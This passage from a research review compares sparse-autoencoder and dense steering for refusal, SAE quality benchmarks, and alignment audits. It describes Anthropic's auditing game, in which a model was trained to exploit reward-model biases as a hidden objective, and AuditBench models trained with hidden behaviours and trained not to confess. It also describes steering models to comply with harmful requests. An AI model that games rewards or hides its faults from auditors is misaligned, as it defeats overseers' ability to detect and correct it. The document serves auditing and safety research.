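| Refusal-SAE | 65.0 | 2.3 | 19.0 | 48.0 | 6.2 |
| SAE-SSV | 78.4 | 5.0 | 2.3 | 48.0 | 5.6 |
| CorrSteer | 43.7 | 23.7 | 20.3 | 46.3 | 16.6 |
| REINS | 26.3 | 63.7 | 2.7 | 45.4 | 26.4 |
| REINS with gate | 26.7 | 62.7 | 2.3 | 49.9 | 0.1 |

Refusal-SAE and CorrSteer reduced harmful answers partly by making the model produce unusable text. REINS mostly replaced harmful answers with refusals. Two other LLM judges gave similar results, with 20 to 25% harmful answers and 61 to 63% refusals. On the smaller Qwen3.5-2B-Base, REINS reduced harmful answers from 88.7% to 24.8%, but 12.8% of answers collapsed.

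When REINS steered every prompt, it changed a quarter of the model's answers to ordinary questions and made it refuse more of the harmless requests in GUISE. The gate removes nearly all of this damage by turning steering on or off based on the prompt. It works much like a difference-in-means detector, but on SAE features instead of raw activations.

The gate opened on 99.3% of harmful test prompts and 3.5% of harmless ones. A developer with a detector this accurate might not need steering. Giving a fixed refusal whenever the gate opens would leave less than 1% of harmful requests answered, compared with 26.7% for REINS with the gate. It would also refuse 3.5% of harmless prompts, some of which a steered model might still answer. Ding and colleagues don't compare REINS with this option. They also calibrated the gate on the same kind of prompts as the test, and detectors often do worse on harmful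 requests disguised in unfamiliar ways.

The results favor REINS over other SAE methods, but the study has no dense baseline, so it doesn't show that SAE features were necessary. GUISE was also unusually hard for the 4B model from the start, because the researchers had revised the prompts until more of them worked on that model.

### Choosing features by how often they fire

Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, looks for a more principled way to build the vector. The method describes a set of texts by how often each SAE feature fires on it. If feature $i$ fires with probability $p_A$ on one set and $p_B$ on another, the difference between the sets on that feature is

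$$j_i = H\!\left(\frac{p_A + p_B}{2}\right) - \frac{H(p_A) + H(p_B)}{2}$$

where $H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event. This is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and it measures how much you learn about which set a text came from by seeing whether the feature fired. A feature that fires 10% of the time on harmful answers and 50% of the time on harmless ones gives 0.15 bits. One that fires equally often on both gives 0.

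Morise estimates how a small push along each decoder direction would change the firing of *all* features, and selects the directions that move the whole pattern fastest towards the harmless answers. A feature that fires about equally often on both sets can therefore be useful, although the more obvious approach of choosing the features with the largest differences would miss it. Of the ten most influential features in the safety test, only four had an obvious link to dangerous content or to agreeing and refusing. The others fired on phrases such as "It's important".

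The safety test is a small part of the paper. An LLM judge rated Llama-3.1-8B's answers to jailbreak prompts from 0 to 5 on eleven aspects of safety. The new method averaged 4.83, while the other conditions, including no steering and two existing SAE methods, averaged 4.61 to 4.79. The new method also had the highest fluency score, 4.99. The unsteered model was already so close to the maximum that no method could have improved it by much. The test also had no dense baseline, and it scored only safety and fluency, so it wouldn't have detected a loss of capability or an increase in over-refusal.

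### Four ways to match two steering methods

Two steering methods can differ in strength as well as quality, and their strengths are often measured on different scales, as they were in RealControlBench. A weak edit will look gentle because it barely changes the model, and a strong one will look effective if the damage it does isn't measured. Luo and colleagues designed a protocol to separate differences in strength from differences in quality.

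They measured how often each method made a chat model comply with harmful requests that it had previously refused. Developers want the opposite, but compliance is a clear behaviour to compare. Both methods used the same labelled examples, so the comparison tests whether an SAE is a better way to make a given change, but not whether it could find a better target.

The first kind of matching is by effect. The researchers adjusted the methods until they produced about the same rate of harmful answers, then compared the cost in capability. The second is by size. For each token, the size of an edit is

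$$\frac{\lVert h' - h\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

so a value of 0.2 means that the edit is a fifth as long as the activation. With the sizes equal, the researchers compared how much each method changed the model's behaviour.

Comparing edits of equal size can still be unfair if one method edits a single layer and the other edits all of them. In a ten-layer model, for example, one method might add a vector of length 1 after layer 5, while the other adds a vector of length 0.1 after every layer. Additions to the residual stream accumulate, so both methods have added a total of 1 by the end. But layer 6 receives the full change from the first method and only half of it from the second, and layer 9 still receives only 0.8 from the second. This example ignores how the layers react to the change, but it shows why a spread-out edit can look weak for its size. The third kind of matching therefore applies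 the dense vector only at the SAE's layer.

The fourth is by subspace. An SAE edit can only move the activation along the decoder directions of its selected features, while a dense vector can move it in any direction. To remove this difference, Luo and colleagues kept only the part of the dense vector that can be built from those decoder directions. For example, if the dense vector is $(3, 4)$ and the features can only change the first entry, that part is $(3, 0)$, which has 60% of the original length. In the experiment, the part they kept had 68 to 84% of the original length.

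### The SAE's advantage reverses on Gemma-2-9B

When their effects were matched, the SAE and the all-layer dense vector were about even on Gemma-2-9B. At the strongest matched setting, the SAE lost about 2 percentage points more than the dense vector on MMLU and 5 more on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

The next table compares SAE and dense-vector edits matched by size. Each number is the SAE's rate of coherent harmful answers minus the dense vector's, so a positive number means the SAE changed the model's behaviour more.

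| Dense vector | Small edit | Medium edit | Large edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All layers | +0.094 | +0.104 | +0.066 |
| Same layer | −0.034 | −0.058 | −0.286 |
| Same layer and subspace | −0.006 | −0.037 | −0.204 |

All the differences except −0.006 are statistically significant. The second row shows that the SAE's larger effect in the first row, from a change of the same size, came from the layer where the dense vector was applied. The first row alone therefore does not show that the SAE is more precise. With large edits, the dense vector at the same layer produced harmful answers 49.6% of the time, compared with 20.9% for the SAE.

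A dense vector restricted to the decoder directions of the selected features reached 41.4% (last row), so those directions were good enough for a much stronger edit than the SAE method produced. The SAE method combined them less effectively.

On this model, SAE steering had a smaller effect than dense steering and did more damage. With large edits, it lowered MMLU scores by 2 to 3 percentage points more, and GSM8K scores by 11 to 12 points more, than the two single-layer dense vectors did.

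As a control, editing an equally large set of random features lowered the GSM8K score from 0.70 to 0.38 but hardly changed the MMLU score. A study that measured only multiple-choice knowledge would have missed this drop.

### Larger advantages without the same-layer test

On Llama-3.1-8B, the SAE's advantage at equal size was much larger, at 0.30 to 0.38. But the dense vector was again spread over all layers, and Luo and colleagues didn't repeat the same-layer test. The dense vector also hardly worked on this model. Even when its edit was more than twice the size of the SAE's, the model gave harmful answers only 5.7% of the time.

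They think this reflects how Llama represents refusal. The CC-Delta study provides a little independent support, because its dense vector acted at a single layer and also achieved nothing on Llama within the 10-point limit. However, that vector was meant to increase refusals, and the study's search over strengths may have been too coarse. The Gemma result is a good reason to doubt the all-layer baseline until someone runs the same-layer test on Llama.

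The comparison on Gemma-2-27B is weaker still. The SAE produced coherent harmful answers 75% of the time, and the best dense setting 43%. But the smallest dense edit was more than twice as large as the SAE's, and larger ones made most of the text incoherent. Nobody has tested a dense edit as small as the SAE's, and the edits weren't matched by layer either. The researchers also compressed this model to 4-bit precision, which left it too poor at maths for them to measure capability lost to steering.

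### Broken text and disagreement between judges

Luo and colleagues counted an answer only if an automatic judge called it unsafe and it passed a coherence check. They added the check because a steered model may write garbled text about a dangerous subject, which the judge may call unsafe even though it helps nobody. The check is a simple program that measures length, word variety, repetition, and the share of characters that are letters.

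The strongest SAE edit on Gemma-2-9B left only 31% of answers coherent. One person read 30 of the answers that the judge had labeled unsafe but the program had labeled incoherent, and found that all 30 were broken text with no real harmful content. The same person read 30 answers from a weaker SAE edit that had passed the program's coherence check, and found that 25 were harmful. These results support the check, but they come from one reader and only 60 answers.

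The researchers also used two judges. Llama Guard, a small safety classifier from Meta, labels each answer safe or unsafe. The HarmBench classifier checks whether the answer does what the harmful request asked for. On Gemma-2-9B, the two judges gave similar rates for most settings, and the SAE had a lower rate than the same-layer dense vector under both.

On Gemma-2-2B they disagreed completely about the SAE. The table shows the rate of coherent harmful answers according to each judge.

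| Edit on Gemma-2-2B | Llama Guard | HarmBench classifier |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, small | 0.302 | 0.121 |
| SAE, medium | 0.354 | 0.063 |
| SAE, large | 0.477 | 0.008 |
| Dense, all layers, large | 0.423 | 0.363 |

As the SAE edit got larger, Llama Guard labeled more answers harmful and the HarmBench classifier labeled fewer. With the large edit, agreement between the two classifiers was no better than chance. If Llama Guard had been the only judge, the SAE would have appeared to beat the dense vector. These answers had already passed the coherence check, so that check doesn't catch text that reads well enough but fails to carry out the request.

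The model's loss of capability supports the second judge's assessment. MMLU scores were 12 to 19 percentage points lower with the SAE edits than with the dense vector, and GSM8K scores were 44 to 50 points lower. The prompts don't seem to explain the judges' disagreement, since the judges gave similar rates on Llama-3.1-8B with prompts from the same source.

Judges can also differ widely on text from unsteered models. Ding and colleagues ran the GUISE prompts on nine such models. On average, the share of answers rated harmful was 72.9% with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, 54.7% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 46.3% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Harmfulness rates from studies with different judges therefore can't be compared directly, even if the prompts are the same.

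### Adding refusals

Luo and colleagues also ran the comparison in the direction a developer would want, by steering Gemma-2-9B to refuse harmful requests it had been answering. Without steering, the model gave harmful answers 90.8% of the time and scored 0.70 on GSM8K.

| Size of edit | Harmful answers: dense | Harmful answers: SAE | GSM8K: dense | GSM8K: SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 0.363 | 0.173 | 0.671 | 0.513 |
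| 0.30 | 0.291 | 0.117 | 0.675 | 0.398 |
| 0.42 | 0.181 | 0.052 | 0.677 | 0.135 |
| 0.47 | 0.142 | 0.004 | 0.677 | 0.041 |

At equal strength, SAE steering prevented more harmful answers than dense steering, but at the highest strength the model could barely do maths. Its text stayed coherent throughout, so a coherence check wouldn't have revealed the damage.

Matching the edits by effect is more useful here than matching them by size, because developers care about safety and capability, not vector length. A dense edit of size 0.42 and an SAE edit of size 0.24 both left the rate of harmful answers at about 18%. The dense edit kept the GSM8K score at 0.68, while the SAE edit reduced it to 0.51. The MMLU score was also higher with the dense edit, at 0.68 compared with 0.63.

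This seems to contradict the CC-Delta results, in which SAE features were better at making a model refuse. But on Gemma-2-9B, the only model steered towards refusal in both studies, CC-Delta and the dense vector were practically tied. The studies also chose their features differently, and Assogba and colleagues found that CC-Delta did much worse without its selection steps. However, they measured capability with MMLU, instruction following and fluency, none of which tests multi-step reasoning. CC-Delta beat the dense vector most clearly on Llama and Qwen, where it could have damaged the models' maths without affecting its utility score.

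## Whether quality scores for sparse autoencoders predict their usefulness

SAEs have done worse than other methods in many comparisons so far, but most of those studies used a few public collections of SAEs, so better SAEs might do better. Testing this requires a way to tell good SAEs from bad ones, and the scores researchers usually rely on are poor guides. SAEs with more accurate reconstructions or more easily described features often do no better on other tests, and SAEs with partly random weights score almost as well as fully trained ones.

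### Reconstruction, sparsity and automatic descriptions

Training rewards an SAE for accurate reconstruction and few active features, so researchers usually grade SAEs on the same two things. They measure sparsity by L0, the average number of features active on a token. They measure reconstruction by the share of variance explained, or by how well the model still predicts text when it runs on the reconstruction. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, define the second measure, loss recovered, as

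$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's prediction error with the original activations, $H^*$ its error with the reconstructions and $H_0$ its error with zeros instead. If these errors are 2.5, 2.7 and 10, the score is $7.3/7.5 = 0.97$. Zeros do so much damage that even a noticeable rise in error leaves the score close to 1.

Neither measure shows whether the features mean anything. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct perfectly with one active feature per token, by having a feature for every possible activation.

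Automatic interpretability scores address meaning more directly, by testing the descriptions that language models write for features. In SAEBench, an LLM judge uses a feature's description to predict which of 14 new passages activate it. Four of the passages do, and the other ten are random. The score is the share of passages the judge classifies correctly. If none of the random passages activated the feature, a judge that always answered "no" would score about 0.71, only 0.14 below a score of 0.85.

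### What SAEBench measures

SAEBench combines loss recovered and automatic interpretability with six other metrics. Karvonen and colleagues used it to evaluate over 200 SAEs of seven designs, trained on Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M.

| Metric | What the researchers do | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Train a probe on the one, two or five features that best match a labelled concept | The probe classifies accurately |
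| Feature absorption | Check whether the features for a first letter respond to all words with that letter | Few gaps |
| Unlearning | Force features for dangerous biology to negative values | Wrong answers about dangerous biology but not about other subjects |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Train a classifier on data in which gender predicts profession, then set the gender features to zero | The classifier goes by profession instead |
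| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Set the features for one class to zero | Only that class's probe gets worse |
| RAVEL | Replace some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" | The model places Paris in Japan but still gives its language as French |

TPP subtracts the average accuracy lost by the other probes from the accuracy lost by the targeted one. Suppose removing the "dentist" features lowers the dentist probe's accuracy from 0.95 to 0.70 and the average accuracy of the other professions' probes from 0.95 to 0.90. The score is then $0.25 - 0.05 = 0.20$. SCR and TPP are meant to be stricter than steering tests. Amplifying a few features can change behaviour even if the concept is spread over many, but removing the concept requires finding all of those features.

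These metrics rank SAEs against each other, and Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that other methods beat SAEs on several of the tasks. In sparse probing, SAE features beat an equal number of individual activation entries, but individual entries are a weak baseline.

### How a feature loses part of its concept

Feature absorption can happen whenever one concept implies another. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of the word "short", which always starts with S. Suppose the first entry of a two-dimensional activation stands for "starts with S" and the second for everything else distinctive about "short". Other words that start with S then have the activation $(1, 0)$, and "short" has $(1, 1)$.

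An SAE could learn one feature with decoder direction $(1, 0)$ for the letter and another with $(0, 1)$ for the word. On "short", both features have a value of 1, so the sparsity penalty from the first section is $2\lambda$. If the SAE instead gives the word feature the direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt2$, that feature alone reconstructs $(1, 1)$ with a value of $\sqrt2$, and the penalty falls to about $1.41\lambda$.

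The letter feature now must not activate on "short", or the reconstruction would contain too much S. An encoder direction of $(1, -1)$ achieves this, because it gives 1 for other S-words and 0 for "short". The feature then seems to mean "starts with S" but has an arbitrary exception. The reconstruction is perfect with or without the exception, so reconstruction scores can't detect it, and the solution with the exception is sparser.

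SAEBench measures absorption with a linear probe trained to recognise first letters. For each word, it compares how much of the probe's direction comes from the letter's main features and how much from others:

$$\text{absorption} = \frac{\text{contribution of other features}}{\text{contribution of other features} + \text{contribution of main features}}$$

For "short", the letter feature contributes 0 and the word feature contributes $\sqrt2 \times 1/\sqrt2 = 1$, so absorption is complete. If the letter feature still contributed 0.4 and the word feature 0.6, the score would be 0.6. The benchmark averages this score over the words that the probe classifies correctly and subtracts the average from 1, so a higher result is better.

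In the same way, a safety monitor that reads one broad feature for explosives might miss a particular explosive that has its own feature, even though the broad feature's description fits almost every example. A probe on raw activations could still use the shared direction, which is why SAEBench can use such a probe as its reference.

### Better reconstruction with worse features

At typical sparsity levels, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight SAEBench metrics, including absorption, RAVEL and SCR, but reconstructed activations slightly less accurately than some other designs. A Matryoshka SAE learns nested groups of features, and the smaller groups have to reconstruct the activation on their own. Training therefore favors general features that cover their whole concept.

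Making SAEs wider also had mixed effects. Going from about 4,000 to 65,000 features generally improved loss recovered and interpretability, but SCR scores fell for most designs and absorption got worse for all of them, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma Scope SAEs with up to 1 million features. They suspect that wider SAEs split concepts into narrower features, which are easier to describe but harder to collect into a complete set.

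No level of sparsity was best on every measure. Fewer active features often helped interpretability, while more active features improved reconstruction and scores on RAVEL and TPP, and reduced feature absorption. The researchers suggest 50 to 150 active features per token as a compromise.

Training details can reverse a ranking of SAE designs. In the first release of *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) reported that newer designs had much worse absorption than the standard ReLU SAE. After they improved the ReLU SAE's training, it had the worst absorption of all. They think it had scored well earlier because many of its features never fired.

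### SAEs trained on a random model

A useful quality score should differ between SAEs trained on a trained language model and SAEs trained on an untrained one. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,000 features on layer 10 of Pythia-1B, and others on the same model with its initial random weights.

SAEs from the trained model did much better than SAEs from the random model on reconstruction, sparse probing and SCR, but only slightly better on interpretability. On TPP, the SAEs from the random model scored higher.

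The researchers warn against treating this as proof that TPP is a bad metric. They designed most of the benchmark to compare SAEs on the same model, and TPP depends on how far a probe's accuracy falls. Probes on the random model started from a lower accuracy, so falls of the same size aren't directly comparable between the two models. In their sparse-probing tasks, for example, ordinary probes reached 94% accuracy on the trained model and 84% on the random one. The 84% figure also shows how accurate a probe can be using information about the input that survives random processing.

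### Dictionaries with frozen random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, avoid the problem of comparing models by keeping the model fixed and randomising parts of the SAE. (Luo and colleagues' random-feature control for steering instead picked random features from a trained SAE.) They trained SAEs with three kinds of restriction:

- a frozen decoder, whose directions stay at their random starting values
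- a frozen encoder, whose directions stay random while the thresholds and decoder learn
- a soft-frozen decoder, whose directions can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their starting values

The main tests used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The table shows the scores that Korznikov and colleagues report for the restricted and fully trained SAEs.

| Measure | Partly random SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
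|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automatic interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Sparse probing | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing (RAVEL) | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The conclusion that these measures can't show that an SAE has found meaningful features is fair. But it doesn't follow that trained SAEs have learned nothing, because the restricted ones also learn. With a frozen decoder, the encoder can still learn to fire on a real concept, and the feature would then deserve a good interpretability score.

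A feature in the soft-frozen decoder can also learn a good deal about a concept. Suppose the feature starts at a random unit direction $r$, perpendicular to the concept's direction $c$. It can move to $0.8r + 0.6c$, which has a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point and 0.6 to the concept. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02.

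### Tests with known features

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by testing SAEs on artificial activations built from known features. Korznikov and colleagues built activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. They gave each SAE exactly 3,200 features and the right sparsity. They counted a true feature as recovered if an SAE feature had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

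When all the true features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of the three recovered 3 out of 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features active on every input, recovered 99.9%. In a more realistic test, where some features were far rarer than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7 to 9%, almost all of them common ones. This matters for safety because signs of dangerous behaviour may be rare in an SAE's training data.

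The failure rate may not carry over to language models. Random directions overlap about five times as much in 100 dimensions as in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304, which makes them harder to separate. SAEs did better on SynthSAEBench, the larger artificial test described earlier. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports average similarities there of between 0.56 and 0.79 for SAE features paired with true ones. Both studies still show that an SAE can reconstruct well without finding the right features.

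### Auditing the benchmark

Chanin, who also worked on SAEBench, used these artificial activations to check the benchmark. A metric that measures quality should score SAEs higher when their features match the true ones more closely. Across 35 SAEs and several controls, sparse probing did this fairly well, with rank correlations from 0.48 to 0.87 on concepts that the SAEs had room to learn. When TPP removed ten features, its correlation was about zero.

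SCR's correlation was 0.65 with ten features removed and −0.64 with 500 removed. Even with ten removed, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs outscored a perfect SAE built from the true features. Karvonen and colleagues had already warned that results change at 500 features, but ten is within the range they recommend.

Chanin also scored SAEs for Gemma-2-2B at many points during training. With 500 features removed, SCR and TPP scores fell as training went on, which would imply that training made the SAEs worse. These SAEs were all trained on the same model, so the warning about comparing different models doesn't apply. The result weakens some of the evidence for Matryoshka SAEs, because SCR and TPP are two of the five metrics on which they did best.

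Some metrics are also too noisy to detect small improvements. Chanin ran each metric five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed, and calculated how far apart the scores from two single runs must be for the difference to be reliable.

| Metric | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one feature | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Sparse probing on 113 datasets, one feature | 0.763 | 0.004 |
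| Automatic interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| SCR, ten features | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.083 |

For TPP, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score itself. In sparse probing, the 0.03 gap between partly random and fully trained SAEs would also be unreliable if each score came from one run, although averaging several runs reduces the noise. Similar scores on such noisy metrics are therefore weak evidence that two SAEs are equally good.

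A metric with low noise may still be unable to separate similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each. Only 7 of 34 measurements clearly distinguished the variants: four reconstruction measures, RAVEL, and two versions of sparse probing on 113 datasets. On several of the others, a different variant scored best with each seed.

Chanin recommends dropping SCR and TPP and considers probing on 113 datasets the most reliable metric. This metric is based on the test that Kantamneni and colleagues used to show that SAE probes do no better on average than ordinary ones. It can identify the better of two SAEs, but a good score doesn't show that either is worth using instead of a linear probe.

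### The same data, different features

Retraining an SAE with a new random seed also changes the features it learns. According to Chanin's summary, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that only about 30% of features were shared between such runs.

The other 70% may still be meaningful. If a model represents more concepts than an SAE has features, two SAEs can learn different subsets of those concepts, or they can split the same concept in different ways. But an auditor who finds no feature for deception in one SAE can't conclude that the model has no such concept, because another training run might produce that feature. The result also weakens the evidence from studies that test a single SAE per layer, since part of a concept's score may depend on the seed.

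### Interpretable SAEs and steering

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (October 2025), Wang, Hu and colleagues examined whether SAEs with higher interpretability scores are better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs, each with 16,000 features, on Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-2-9B, using five designs and six sparsity levels.

They measured interpretability with SAEBench's automatic score on 1,000 features per SAE. To measure steering, they sampled 100 of these features and followed AxBench's procedure, but with six steering strengths instead of 14.

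They compared the two rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of SAE pairs that both scores rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The result was 0.298, so the more interpretable SAE in a pair was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Part of this link may come from the test itself, because the steering judge looks for the concept in a feature's description, so an accurate description can raise both scores.

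The correlation between quality scores and usefulness was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.543 for those with about 50 active features per token. It was −0.219 for those with about 520. Both figures are uncertain because each is based on only 15 SAEs.

Wang and colleagues then kept only features with a large effect on the model's next-token probabilities. Their measure, Δ Token Confidence, amplifies a feature and records the change in

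$$C = -\log p_{\max}$$

where $p_{\max}$ is the probability of the most likely next token. If amplifying a feature raises that probability from 0.3 to 0.6, $C$ falls from 1.20 to 0.51, a change of −0.69. The method keeps features with large changes in either direction.

| Features used for steering | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
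| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Δ Token Confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Wang and colleagues report an average improvement of 52.52% over Arad and colleagues' output score, but that number is the gap, in percentage points, between the two methods' gains over unselected features. Comparing the averages in their table gives an improvement of about 30%. Even this may be too high, because Wang and colleagues tried several subsets of features for each SAE and kept the one that steered best.

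After selection, the link with interpretability largely disappeared. The 2025 version of the paper correlates interpretability with steering *gain*, the percentage by which selection improved each SAE's score, and finds a correlation of −0.069. But an SAE that already steers well has less room for a large percentage gain. Since such SAEs also tended to be more interpretable, using gain makes a negative result more likely.

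The version published at ICLR avoids this problem by using the steering score after selection. In that version, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of 0.082 between interpretability and steering score (95% confidence interval −0.056 to 0.224). A developer who picked the more interpretable of two SAEs would get the better one for steering only about 54% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from guessing.

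Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the features that steer most effectively. Their data support a narrower claim, that an SAE's average interpretability score is a poor predictor of how well its best features will steer. The score describes the whole SAE and not the selected features, so a clearly described feature could still be a better choice than an obscure one from the same SAE.

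## Finding problems nobody has labelled

Most of the comparisons so far gave each method a known concept to detect or steer towards, and SAEs usually lost. But auditors often don't know what they are looking for, and they can't train a linear probe on a problem nobody has thought of. SAEs should have an advantage here. They have helped find hidden problems in several tests, but so have other methods that need no labels. In a benchmark of 56 models with hidden behaviours, varied questioning worked much better than SAE features.

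### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the mixed results for SAEs follow a pattern. SAEs have done worse than other methods in tests where researchers choose a concept and use each method to act on it, such as AxBench and the 113 probing datasets. They have done better in tests where researchers have a question and want to know which concept answers it. That concept can be a familiar one. For example, a researcher who knows what surprise is may not know that surprising headlines get more clicks.

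Their best example is a method that Movva and others developed for generating hypotheses. A researcher might have 10,000 headlines and know how many clicks each one got. The researcher trains an SAE on embeddings of the headlines (vectors that represent whole texts), picks the features that best predict clicks and has a language model describe them. Suppose headlines that activate one feature average 130 clicks, the rest average 100, and the model describes the feature as "expresses surprise". The researcher then has a language model label every headline for surprise and checks whether the difference in clicks holds for those labels.

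Movva's team compared this method with prompting a language model for hypotheses, topic modelling, counting short phrases, and using the embeddings without an SAE. The SAE produced more statistically significant hypotheses, and human raters found them more helpful. None of the other methods started from a list of concepts either, so the SAE outperformed them at discovery. But the task was to explain patterns in a dataset, and those explanations are easier to check than claims about a hidden fault in a model.

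Peng and colleagues point out that the final check makes an unreliable feature less harmful. If the feature misses half the surprising headlines, the new labels will correct for that, whereas a monitor that misses half of all attacks has failed. However, the check only catches false leads, and a missed problem is the more serious mistake in a safety audit. If the SAE has no feature for a problem, the auditor has nothing to check, and the features an SAE learns depend partly on its random seed.

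Their explanation of why SAEs lose on known concepts is less convincing. They say that a probe on the original activation has more information to use than a probe on the SAE's reconstruction. This limits what an SAE probe can achieve with unlimited data. With little data, discarding irrelevant information could help, yet Kantamneni and colleagues found no average gain even with a handful of examples. AxBench even took its concepts from SAE features. SAEs could have won these tests, so the test design doesn't fully explain their losses.

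Sorting past results into two groups also doesn't show that SAEs are good at discovery. A fair test needs a problem that the organisers know about and the auditors don't, and the same budget for every auditor. The test should also compare the SAE with methods that need no labels for the problem, such as questioning the model or searching its training data. Beating a probe would be weak evidence, because an auditor who could train one would already know what the problem was.

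### The first auditing game

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a test of this kind, called an auditing game. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model.

The objective was to get high scores from reward models, the systems that rate a language model's answers during training. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights march 25*, the researchers trained the model on invented documents describing 52 reward model biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases. The model also exploited the other five, so it seems to have learned a general objective as well as 47 separate behaviours.

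Two teams could use SAEs, and both quickly found features related to reward-model bias, which led them to the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded, so one of the two teams without SAEs must have found the objective too, and an SAE was therefore useful but not necessary. There were only four teams, and they differed in skill as well as access, so the game can't show how much the SAE added. The teams also couldn't play again, because they knew the answer.

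A language model can play the same game repeatedly without remembering the answer, so Anthropic had models replay this one. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent that could chat with the target model, use interpretability tools and search the training data by meaning. It solved the game 13% of the time under realistic conditions. It often fixated on an early hypothesis, but pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. These rates may be too high, because Anthropic had used the same game to develop the agent.

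Both the interpretability tools and the data search were key to winning. In one run, the agent guessed from the model's activations that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this in an ordinary conversation by asking for advice on a trip to Switzerland. It is hard to say how much of the success came from the activations and how much from the conversation.

Using conversation alone, a second Anthropic agent found seven of ten behaviours planted in other test models. It held hundreds of conversations in parallel, but a person had to review the many transcripts of possible problems it produced.

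### AuditBench: 56 models with something to hide

A single planted objective might suit one method, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 test models from Llama-3.3-70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety, encouraging users to become emotionally attached, or criticising AI regulation when specific laws come up. They trained each behaviour into the model with either sample conversations or 40,000 invented documents describing it. They then trained the model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

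The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. In each audit it could write 25,000 tokens and then make ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them matched the hidden behaviour. It always had ordinary chat access and usually one additional tool. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits per target with each tool, so each percentage in the table covers 896 audits.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Behaviour found (%) |
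|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| Text completion, many prompts | 58.0 |
| Writing the user's messages, many prompts | 53.2 |
| Prefilling, many prompts | 51.6 |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9 |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3 |

The three best tools don't use the model's activations. Text completion has the model continue raw text without the chat format, a second tool has it write what a user might say next, and prefilling makes its answer begin with chosen words. For each, another language model writes many different prompts and collects the results. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the tools did no better than ordinary chat.

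SAE features helped little on any type of target. Steering towards honesty made audits worse because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. The benchmark includes no linear probes, but the honesty vector is similar to one, since it comes from labelled examples of a general property rather than of the hidden behaviour itself. A deception probe would use the same kind of labels and might create false leads too.

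How much tools that use activations helped depended on how the researchers had trained the target model. When the target was trained on documents and had weaker training against confessing, five such tools averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. With stronger training against confessing, they averaged 3.5 to 3.8 points below chat alone. When the behaviour came from sample conversations and the training against confessing was strong, no tool, whether or not it used activations, improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

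### Why SAE features helped so little

SAE features did help in some cases. On one model that opposed AI regulation, the agent with only chat found the behaviour in 1 of 16 audits. With SAE features it succeeded in 8, because features about AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. But other tools helped more. The agent succeeded in 15 audits with text completion, 15 with prefilling with many prompts, and 14 with activation oracles.

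An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracle and the SAE each read activations from 50 generic prompts, although at different layers. The oracle's better result therefore suggests that the form of the SAE's output was part of the problem. The SAE tool returned lists of up to 50 features per token, while the oracle returned sentences.

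The agent also failed to use good evidence. On a model that cheated at programming problems by hardcoding the answers to tests, the SAE found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked only general questions about puzzles and code. Claude Haiku 4.5 is well behind the strongest models of 2026, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may make better use of such evidence.

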